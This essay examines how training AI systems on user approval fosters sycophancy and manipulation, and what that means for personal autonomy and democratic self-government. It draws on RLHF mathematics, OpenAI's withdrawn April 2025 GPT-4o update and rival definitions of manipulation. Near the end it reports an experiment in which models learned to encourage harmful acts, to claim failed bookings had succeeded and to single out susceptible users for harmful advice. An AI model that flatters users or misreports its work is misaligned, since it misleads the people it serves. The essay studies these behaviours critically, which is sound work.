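# Manipulation through user approval and its effect on autonomy and democratic self-government

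## The argument and its terms

Companies shape many AI systems partly around what users like. They collect ratings, ask people to choose between two answers, and track how long sessions last and whether people come back, then adjust the product towards whatever scored well. Some philosophers, computer scientists and political theorists fear that systems built this way will steer people by pleasing them, and that people will become worse at running their own lives and at governing themselves collectively. Critics doubt that pleasing people does them much harm, or think the effects on politics could just as easily be good.

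*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. For some participants, the researchers set the model to endorse the user's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. For the rest, they set it to disapprove. People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. They also thought its answers were better and were more inclined to use it again.

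The experiment had no neutral group, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The figures therefore show the gap between endorsement and disapproval, but not how much of it comes from the flattery and how much from the criticism. The situation it tested is fairly common. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

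### Terms

*User approval* means any signal that a user liked a response or a product, such as a rating, a choice between answers, a longer session, or a return visit. These signals differ in how much thought goes into them. Clicking a thumbs-up is a judgment, however quick, but a person may stay for two hours because they find the conversation valuable or because they find it hard to stop.

*Approval optimisation* means training or selecting a system so that it receives more user approval. Training is the more familiar method, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers collect people's choices between answers and train the model to give the kind of answer such people would prefer. But a company that tests two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with more return visits is also optimising for approval, even if it used no ratings in training.

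*Sycophancy* means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what truth or good advice warrants. Telling a user who is right that they are right is therefore not sycophantic. The distinction is old. An essay in Time on flattery by AI cites Plutarch, who wrote around 100 AD that a flatterer tries to please in everything, while a true friend does what is right.

Earlier research mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure it more broadly. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the reply flatters the user even though it contradicts their statement. Nobody can look up whether such a reply is warranted, so the researchers used human judgments as the standard. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members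 had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and found that 11 leading AI models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. A Reddit forum has its own norms, but the result held up when the researchers used paid online workers as judges instead.

Sycophancy is one result of optimising for user approval, though the two are easily confused. People also like clear, patient and correct answers, so optimising for approval tends to produce those too. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment, but its definition is disputed, and sycophancy counts as manipulation under some definitions and not others.

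*Autonomy* is the capacity to form one's own beliefs and aims and to act on them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a conversation with an AI assistant could interfere with it, using the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. The person might instead have the facts right but, under pressure they do not notice, rank economic need above conservation when that does not reflect their values. Or their beliefs and values might be unaffected, but they might ask the assistant to write a public comment and submit it even though it does not express their position.

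These are failures of outcome. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the person who submits the wrong comment still has the capacity to write a better one, so evidence of such failures bears on autonomy only indirectly. One bad comment is compatible with an intact capacity, though a long run of them would raise doubts about it. They also don't count every lost skill as a loss of autonomy. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is no less in charge of their life.

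Autonomy also differs from productivity. *Greatness and the Machine*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, which funds AI prototypes and runs fellowships for technologists, follows an imaginary journalist called Elena. She begins by having an assistant summarise documents and ends by relying on it for her questions and her angle. She files stories faster than ever, and her editor is delighted. The essay concludes that she has plenty of agency but has lost her autonomy, because she no longer frames the question or weighs what matters. That conclusion is open to dispute, since Elena may have sensibly delegated the dull part of her job, but the distinction is useful because a measure of productivity would miss the change.

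*Collective self-government* is a people's capacity to form shared judgments and act on them through institutions it can hold to account. The definition follows *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, who call it "collective self-determination". They divide the capacity into a social half, which requires that citizens can form, contest and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and a political half, which requires that institutions register what citizens want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results. Damage to either half, or to the connection between them, counts as damage to collective self-government.

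### The five steps

"Provider" means the company that trains or runs an AI system and can change how it behaves. With these terms, the argument can be stated as follows.

1. Providers select AI systems for user approval.
2. Some of what wins approval influences users in ways that do not serve them.
3. Under this influence users' judgment or independence weakens, while the users stay content.
4. Across millions of users, this damages collective decisions.
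5. Those who control the systems, or the systems themselves, gain power.

Step 1 is an empirical claim. Anyone with a provider's training records and product metrics could settle it for that provider, but outsiders seldom have access to them.

The claim in step 2, that approval rewards influence which does not serve the user, is partly empirical and partly philosophical. An experiment can show that flattering replies earn better ratings and leave people less willing to apologise, but it cannot show on its own that this is bad for them, since the other person may really have been at fault. The claim also requires an account of what serves a person, whether that is satisfaction, what they would want after reflection, or some good that does not depend on their wants.

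Step 3 depends even more on philosophy, because it includes the words "while the users stay content". Researchers can test whether people reason less well or check fewer claims after months with an assistant. But if a good life consists simply in getting what one wants, a contented user has lost nothing that matters, even if they do poorly on those tests. The step therefore needs an account of autonomy on which a person can lose it without minding.

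Sharma and colleagues examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations they rated moderate or severe received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This could mean that short-term approval conflicts with long-term interests or, as they acknowledge, that people have a robust desire to defer.

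Step 4's move from individuals to a whole society is empirical but very hard to test, since nobody can rerun a country's history under different conditions. It also presupposes a standard for judging collective decisions to be worse and not merely different. Step 5 is mostly a prediction about who will benefit, but it also raises the conceptual question of whether a company has power over people if it has never intended or used the influence its product gives it.

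Each step of the argument could be false even if the others are true. A provider might train mainly on written principles and expert checks, so that user approval has little weight. Users might mostly approve of answers that benefit them, as when someone asks why the tax office rejected a form and rates the correct answer highly. Bad influence one evening might not affect a person's judgment the next morning. Millions of individual errors might cancel out if flattery confirms voters on both sides equally, and the election result would then be the same, though the two sides may like each other less. And a society might make bad decisions without anyone gaining from them.

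A five-step argument like this is weaker than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each step an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%, so that person should think the full argument is more likely wrong than right. They could still take the first three steps seriously, because the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

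The later conclusions can also be true for other reasons. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a government agency that invites public comments and verifies the identity of everyone who submits one. If most people have AI write their comments, the agency can no longer infer effort or strength of feeling from a well-written comment, and may misjudge what the public wants. Collective self-government then suffers even though nobody has been flattered and no citizen's judgment has weakened. Citizens could also gradually lose power because AI replaces their labour, a scenario discussed in the literature on gradual disempowerment. If approval optimisation proves harmless, that removes only one of the reasons for expecting these outcomes.

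### Coercion, censorship and propaganda

Coercion uses a threat or a penalty to deter refusal. A chatbot user can close the window at any time, but according to the argument, the trouble is that they would rather not. Censorship keeps information from people who might look for it. In the quarrel, the user could ask for the sister's side of the story but has no reason to. Sycophancy partly resembles censorship, since Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, but this omission can happen without anyone wanting to hide that perspective.

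People most often confuse this worry with propaganda, because AI is used for that too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that in January 2024 an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice, which urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Somebody chose that message to get a particular result, whereas approval optimisation involves no message chosen in advance. If both parties to a quarrel consult the same chatbot, it may tell each of them that the other was to blame, because its answers change to please the user.

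This affects which evidence is relevant. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviews trials in which researchers had AI models write political messages. In one, texts by GPT-3, by now a very old model, raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or tighter gun control by about 2 to 4%. Such trials show that machine-written text can move opinion towards a chosen target, but not that systems optimised for approval move opinion in any particular direction when nobody has chosen one. A provider whose product had won people's trust by pleasing them might still go on to promote a message of its own, which is part of what step 5 covers.

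### Scale and the main positions

The argument has practical importance because so many people use these systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). An influence that reached only one in a thousand of them would affect 1.2 million people in a week. The figure is self-reported and includes everyone who used the product, even those who wanted a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. It does not show how many users seek advice or are swayed by what they get.

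Cosmos Institute sees the danger more in comfort and lost habits than in who owns the machines, following Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a mild power that keeps citizens in permanent childhood. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see it in institutions, and argue that AI systems that behave well in every conversation can still do harm in aggregate. Cheng and colleagues treat sycophancy as a harm in its own right, one that market forces alone are unlikely to correct. Summerfield and colleagues expect mixed effects, and match each risk to democracy with an opportunity. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado argues that commercial competition and users' choices mostly determine how much AI systems flatter, so public debate could become stronger or weaker. Others would defend users who are content to defer, arguing that adults may hand over decisions if they wish. Sharma and colleagues do not go that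 far, but they accept that deference is not a problem in itself.

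## How user approval becomes what a system is trained for

Outsiders can rarely check directly how far a provider selects its systems for user approval, but the best-known training method is public. Its mathematics shows how a slight preference for agreement among the people who judge answers can become a strong tendency in the trained model. Whether those people do prefer agreement, and whether other parts of training counteract this tendency, are empirical questions with less clear answers.

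### From paired answers to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three stages. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, mostly by having it imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect people's choices between answers and train a preference model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the preference model scores highly.

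In the second stage, a rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer agrees, and the other politely says that it is not. Thousands of such choices give the developers a list of winners and losers, but the third stage needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives every answer a score, which researchers call the reward, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

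P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer has about a 73% chance. The developers train the preference model to assign the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. Because the model is a neural network, it can then score answers that no rater saw. It uses whatever features distinguished the chosen answers from the rejected ones, which can include agreement with the user.

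The formula can also be used to calculate the reward gap from how often raters choose each answer. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, where ln is the natural logarithm.

### How a small gap grows

In the third stage the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can go too far, because the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and some answers score well without being good. Lambert calls the problem over-optimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it stood before this stage. They maximise

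average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the base model, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two differ. It averages, over the answers the new model gives, the logarithm of how much likelier the new model is than the base model to give them. It is zero when the two behave identically. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away, so a small β makes movement cheap.

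This problem has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives in the following form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x. On the right, π₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of giving the same answer, and exp(r(x, y)/β) is a weight that grows exponentially with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of probability times weight over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

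Suppose the base model agrees with the user half the time and corrects them half the time. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so a gap of 0.20 means that training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and the trained model agrees about 88% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 55, and the model agrees about 98% of the time. The model would match the raters, who chose agreement 55% of the time, only at β = 1.

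The penalty explains why the first figure stops at 88%. Moving from 50% to 88% agreement raises the average reward by about 0.077 and adds about 0.033 to the penalty. Moving from 50% to 100% would raise the reward by 0.100 but increase the penalty by 0.069, leaving a smaller net gain.

The result also depends on how often the base model agrees with the false claim. If it does so only 1% of the time, training with β = 0.1 raises the rate to about 7%. Optimisation magnifies whichever preference the data contain, so if 55% of the raters had chosen the correction, agreement would have fallen from 50% to about 12%.

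Real training is messier than this because answers differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, and training algorithms only approximate the exact solution. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Some developers skip the separate preference model and train directly on the choices, using the method from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). That method aims at the same solution, so the same arithmetic applies.

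### The condition for amplification

The example assumed that raters lean towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what has to be true in general. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and let A equal 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that does not. Under the exact solution above, they prove that for each prompt

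change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

(Their β is the inverse of this one.) Cov is the covariance over the answers the base model would give. Since Z(x) is always positive, training increases agreement on a prompt if and only if the covariance is positive, which means that endorsing answers have a larger average weight than correcting ones.

When optimisation is weak (a large β), this reduces to checking whether endorsing answers have the higher average reward. Under stronger optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0.1, while 99% of endorsing answers get 0 and the remaining 1% get 1. Corrections have the higher average, and training at β = 1 makes them more common. At β = 0.1, the few high-reward endorsing answers are weighted so heavily that a model that started at 50% agreement ends at about 99%.

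Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one can create it. The gap depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that the endorsing answer wins, so a majority for agreement doesn't guarantee that the reward favours it. Suppose endorsing answers win 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. They win about 54% of comparisons overall, but the average is about −0.09, so the reward favours correction. A few excellent corrections in a data set could therefore push a model towards truthfulness even if raters mostly liked agreement.

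Who the raters are may also matter. People might choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The second motive should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent raters do. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users are riskier training data than the choices of hired workers, because the people clicking are the ones who hold the mistaken belief.

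The researchers tested the main result on factual questions, adding to each either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available preference models gave the endorsing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and favoured the correcting answers on the rest. The researchers then drew N answers per prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one, which is another way of optimising for the reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and rarer on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

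The proof assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and the preference models in commercial systems may differ from public ones. Still, the effect was in the direction the theory predicts.

### Do human choices favour flattery?

An early demonstration was *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from paid workers, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer the workers preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful answers. Optimising against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

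A newer audit from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the case. It separates justified from unjustified agreement with the user's claim. An AI grader, which matched human labels on about 92% of test items, rated how far each answer in three public data sets validated the user.

| Data set | Who chose | Chosen answer more validating | Chosen answer less validating | Gap |
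|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers in the role of user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The two answers were equally validating in the remaining comparisons. Excluding those, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in the first two data sets and 52% in the third.

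Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often largest where the user was right. Where the user was wrong, the results varied by data set. For moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

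This is compatible with the proof. In the worked example a 55% preference became 88% agreement, so a weak preference can have a strong effect. The effect depends on which way raters lean when the user is wrong, and that seems to vary with who is choosing and the instructions they are given. A preference model might also overgeneralise. If most users in the data are right, it could learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they audited the choices without training a model on them.

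Sycophancy can arise without any user approval. Developers sometimes replace human raters with an AI judge that follows written grading criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make such a judge reward agreement, including supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that emphasised one of these values, and others on criteria that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. The gap had been 0.3 points at step 10.

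The effect is modest, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. Another 20 values, picked at random, gave gaps in both directions. Still, the effect means that a model's sycophancy doesn't prove its provider trained it on what users like.

Providers also train for things other than approval. Lambert describes preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A model rewarded for solving an equation gains nothing from agreeing with a wrong solution. Approval's influence therefore depends on the mix of training, and one provider has described what happened when that mix changed for one of its models.

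### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to the second account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like them. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary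 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical calculation shows how changing the weights of two reward signals could move a model from favoring correction to favoring agreement. Suppose the primary signal gives correction 0.1 more reward than agreement, while the thumbs signal gives agreement 0.2 more than correction. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total, correction leads by 0.04, and with β = 0.05 a model that started at 50% agreement falls to about 31%. If the primary signal's share is 60% instead, agreement leads by 0.02, and the model rises from 50% agreement to about 60%.

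OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test in its launch process measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose to go with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

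Besides flattering users, the released model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, by OpenAI's own description. A complaint on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, describes "absurd, unearned praise" and quotes the model calling a user "divine and chosen", though nobody has verified that exchange. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

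The first step of the argument holds for this product, because OpenAI used user approval both as a reward signal and as the reason to release the update. The accounts are less conclusive about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, wrote that each change "may have played a part", and gave no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal. The episode also counts against the idea that providers train for approval alone, since another signal had been limiting sycophancy until the update weakened that signal.

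OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block launches over concerns about behaviour. It also said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. That would favour answers people still value after a month over answers that please them immediately, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of user approval.

### Selection after training

The best public evidence of selection between finished versions of a product is OpenAI's description of its A/B tests, which compare thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and "usage patterns". The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Keeping the version that users like best resembles drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, except that the company keeps a whole model. If users slightly favour the more agreeable version each time, a series of such tests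 would make the product more agreeable, even if nobody intended it. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not report how agreeableness changed over the earlier updates.

The evidence that retention targets reward flattery is weaker still. A company might set a goal for the share of users who come back within a month, and flattery would help meet it if flattered users return more often. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests that they do, but it measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a retention target.

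*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied discussions on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found a widespread belief that OpenAI deliberately made the chatbot flatter people to keep them engaged. One user cited an earlier system prompt that told the model to match the user's "vibe". But OpenAI could just as well have written that instruction to make conversations feel natural.

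Memory works differently. It gives the model stored facts about the user along with the next question, so the model has more to agree with, but it does not select among responses. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar setup on 14 models, none among the newest, by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a message written to invite sycophancy. When the profile matched the user in the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

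The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to be difficult, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often memory misleads real people. Pressure within a single conversation can have a similar effect. Jittham (2026) reports in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* that the accuracy of six older models fell by 6.3 points on average when a user contradicted them about whether hotel reviews were genuine.

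### Can the market correct it?

If people dislike flattery, a provider that flatters them will lose customers, and selecting for user approval should make systems less sycophantic. Rozado's view of the market allows for this outcome, and the GPT-4o episode offers some support for it. OpenAI reversed the update within days of its release, amid much publicity. Willison wrote at the time, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it was "a big story" and that several journalists had already contacted him about it.

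But users had also approved the same model in the A/B test. The two reactions may measure different things, since users give a thumbs-up based on how one answer felt but often complain after many answers, once the praise has begun to look automatic. The update was also an extreme case, and a model that flattered people half as much might have passed the same A/B test without making the news.

Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, after OpenAI had restored the older version. Users recognised flattery by its stock phrases ("Beautiful", "Perfect"). Some compared ChatGPT's answers with those of rival systems or asked the same question in different ways, and others proposed ideas they knew were bad and watched the model praise them. Around 8% of the discussion was about custom instructions for making the model more critical. Other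 people learned to skip the compliments, moved to a competitor, or stopped consulting AI about personal matters. All of this is what one would expect from the market argument.

Some users in the same discussions wanted the opposite. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. People dealing with trauma, depression or isolation described the validation as a real help, and some complained when ChatGPT was cold. The percentages are rough because the researchers estimated them from word lists, and people who post on a forum about ChatGPT are not typical users, so the figures cannot show that the public is evenly split. But they suggest that a competitive market would give users whichever they prefer, flattery or bluntness, perhaps through a setting in the same product.

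Relying on users to notice flattery is also difficult because several of the methods Noshin and colleagues describe work only for someone who already knows the right answer or suspects a problem. A founder can discover that the model praises everything by giving it a deliberately weak business plan, but one who believes in the plan has little reason to check the same praise. One user in the study gave up a project after realising that their certainty it would succeed came from flattery.

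Market pressure should therefore work best against flattery that users can see. A provider could satisfy many of its critics by removing the compliment from the start of every answer, even if the model still agreed with mistaken users just as often. Users can punish that kind of agreement only if they discover that they were wrong, connect the mistake with the chatbot's answer, and care enough to complain or leave. They may discover a mistake in computer code within minutes, because the program fails, but someone whose chatbot took their side in a quarrel may never learn that they were wrong.

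## When winning approval becomes manipulation

Whether a chatbot that wrongly takes a user's side has manipulated them depends on how manipulation is defined, and a single case makes the rival definitions easier to compare. Suppose a man cancels on his father's birthday dinner an hour beforehand because he is tired. He asks a chatbot whether this was unreasonable, and it answers, "Not at all. You listened to what you needed, and that takes strength." He feels better, clicks thumbs-up and does not ring his father. Assume also that he was being rather selfish, and that the chatbot answered this way because its training rewarded replies that users liked.

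### One reply under several definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) specifies that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The desire to hear that one has done nothing wrong is such a weakness, so the birthday reply meets that part of the definition. It is harder to say whether the influence is hidden. The man can read the praise but cannot see why the chatbot produced it, and he may take it for an assessment of his conduct when it mostly reflects what earlier users enjoyed reading.

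Suppose a chatbot user knows that chatbots tend to flatter, as many users do, and the praise works on him anyway. If manipulation must be hidden, then on a strict reading this is not manipulation, although it affects him in the same way. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, come close to accepting this. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. Neither word fits this user well, because nobody gave him an argument and he could have closed the window. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, which seems about right for flattery.

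The philosopher Robert Noggle defends a different account, on which manipulation is a kind of trickery. The manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake, such as holding a false belief, feeling a misplaced emotion or giving too much weight to a minor consideration. The man feels proud when some guilt would be fitting, and he gives his tiredness more weight than his father's disappointment. This account explains how flattery can manipulate someone who knows about it, since people can recognise a trick and still fall for it.

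The account still needs a standard for which feelings are mistaken. If the father had told his son to stay at home whenever he was tired, the same reply would have been legitimate comfort. Noggle also judges the mistake by the influencer's own standards, so a friend who sincerely thought the cancellation was admirable would not be manipulating anyone. It is unclear whether a chatbot has standards of its own to violate.

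Michael Klenk, another philosopher, thinks that manipulation is a form of carelessness. On his account, a manipulator wants to produce some effect in a person and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. This closely fits approval optimisation, because the man's thumbs-up counts the same in training whether the reply helped him see his situation more clearly or only relieved him. But the account is very broad, since even a correct and well-argued answer would count as manipulative if the system gave it only because such answers please people. Few providers are completely indifferent to reasons, either. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for correct answers as well as popular ones, so its indifference was at most partial.

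Carroll and colleagues don't choose a single definition. They identify four features that existing definitions combine in different ways.

| Feature | Meaning | The birthday reply |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The behaviour raises the system's reward in training | Present, if users liked such replies |
| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how the behaviour affects some objective | Unclear from one reply |
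| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to change them | Partial: he sees the praise but not its origin |
| Harm | On one proposal, the person would have been better off without the behaviour | Present, if he would otherwise have rung his father and been glad of it |

These features often occur separately. A system may have an incentive to flatter but never do so, because it had too little training to learn that flattery is rewarded. Influence can also exploit a weakness and do good. When a government makes organ donation the default, many more people register, largely because changing a default takes effort. Carroll and colleagues note that some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would call it harmful because it overrides people's deliberation.

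Even if the birthday reply is manipulative, it may not reduce the man's autonomy. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation undermines autonomy. Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology undermines people's autonomy. If Klenk and Hancock are right, evidence for the argument's second step does not automatically support the third, that users' judgment or independence weakens.

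### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

One objection is that manipulation has to be intentional, and a chatbot has no intentions. A broken thermometer, for example, misleads people without manipulating them.

Carroll and colleagues define intent without making any claim about minds. In their sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One test, which they take from earlier work on identifying agents, is to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the system adapts. If flattery stopped pleasing a certain kind of user and the system stopped flattering them, the flattery would seem to serve a purpose. A faulty thermometer, by contrast, would keep giving the same wrong reading whatever effect that reading had.

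The test is less clear for a finished chatbot, because it adapts mostly during training. A stricter definition by Henry Ashton, a co-author of the paper, requires that the system can observe when the result occurs and foresees that its action will cause it. A chatbot that never learns about the man's thumbs-up may not meet this definition. It might flatter him without planning to, because training favored flattery, much as butterflies have eyespots because startling birds helped earlier generations survive.

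Another possible answer to the objection is that the provider certainly has purposes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that intent could come from the designers, the product's purpose, the user or, as in negligence law, foreseeable effects. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that even humans can manipulate without intending to, if they pursue an aim and are reckless about the means. A company that trains on thumbs-up clicks without checking how its model gets them would fit that description. Since the GPT-4o episode, no large provider can plausibly claim that the result is unforeseeable.

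A third option is to drop intent from the definition, but then accidents count as manipulation. During training, a system tries out many replies more or less at random, and one of them might flatter somebody harmfully. Franklin and colleagues keep intent in their definition to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern.

The objection therefore counts against blaming the chatbot, but it barely weakens the argument's second step. That step requires only that training systematically favours influence that exploits people's judgment, whatever the system intends and whoever is responsible, and experiments can test whether it does.

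### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what a model would learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings if some users rewarded harmful behaviour. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, talk to simulated users played by other language models, and the simulated users rated the conversations. The researchers then trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using a method that learns from single ratings rather than paired answers, and repeated the cycle several times.

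They built four environments:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use, theft or violence, and rewarded the model for giving it. The model learned to encourage them.
- When users asked for help with booking, say, a flight, the booking tool failed, but they could not see this. They disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.
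- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with views it could infer from the question, however extreme they were.

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. They also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model.

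In these first tests every user rewarded the harmful behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy environment with a small share of susceptible users, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to use background information to tell the two groups apart, and gave harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and proper advice to everyone else. The susceptible users' profiles suggested they were gullible or overdependent, but the result held when the researchers removed this hint.

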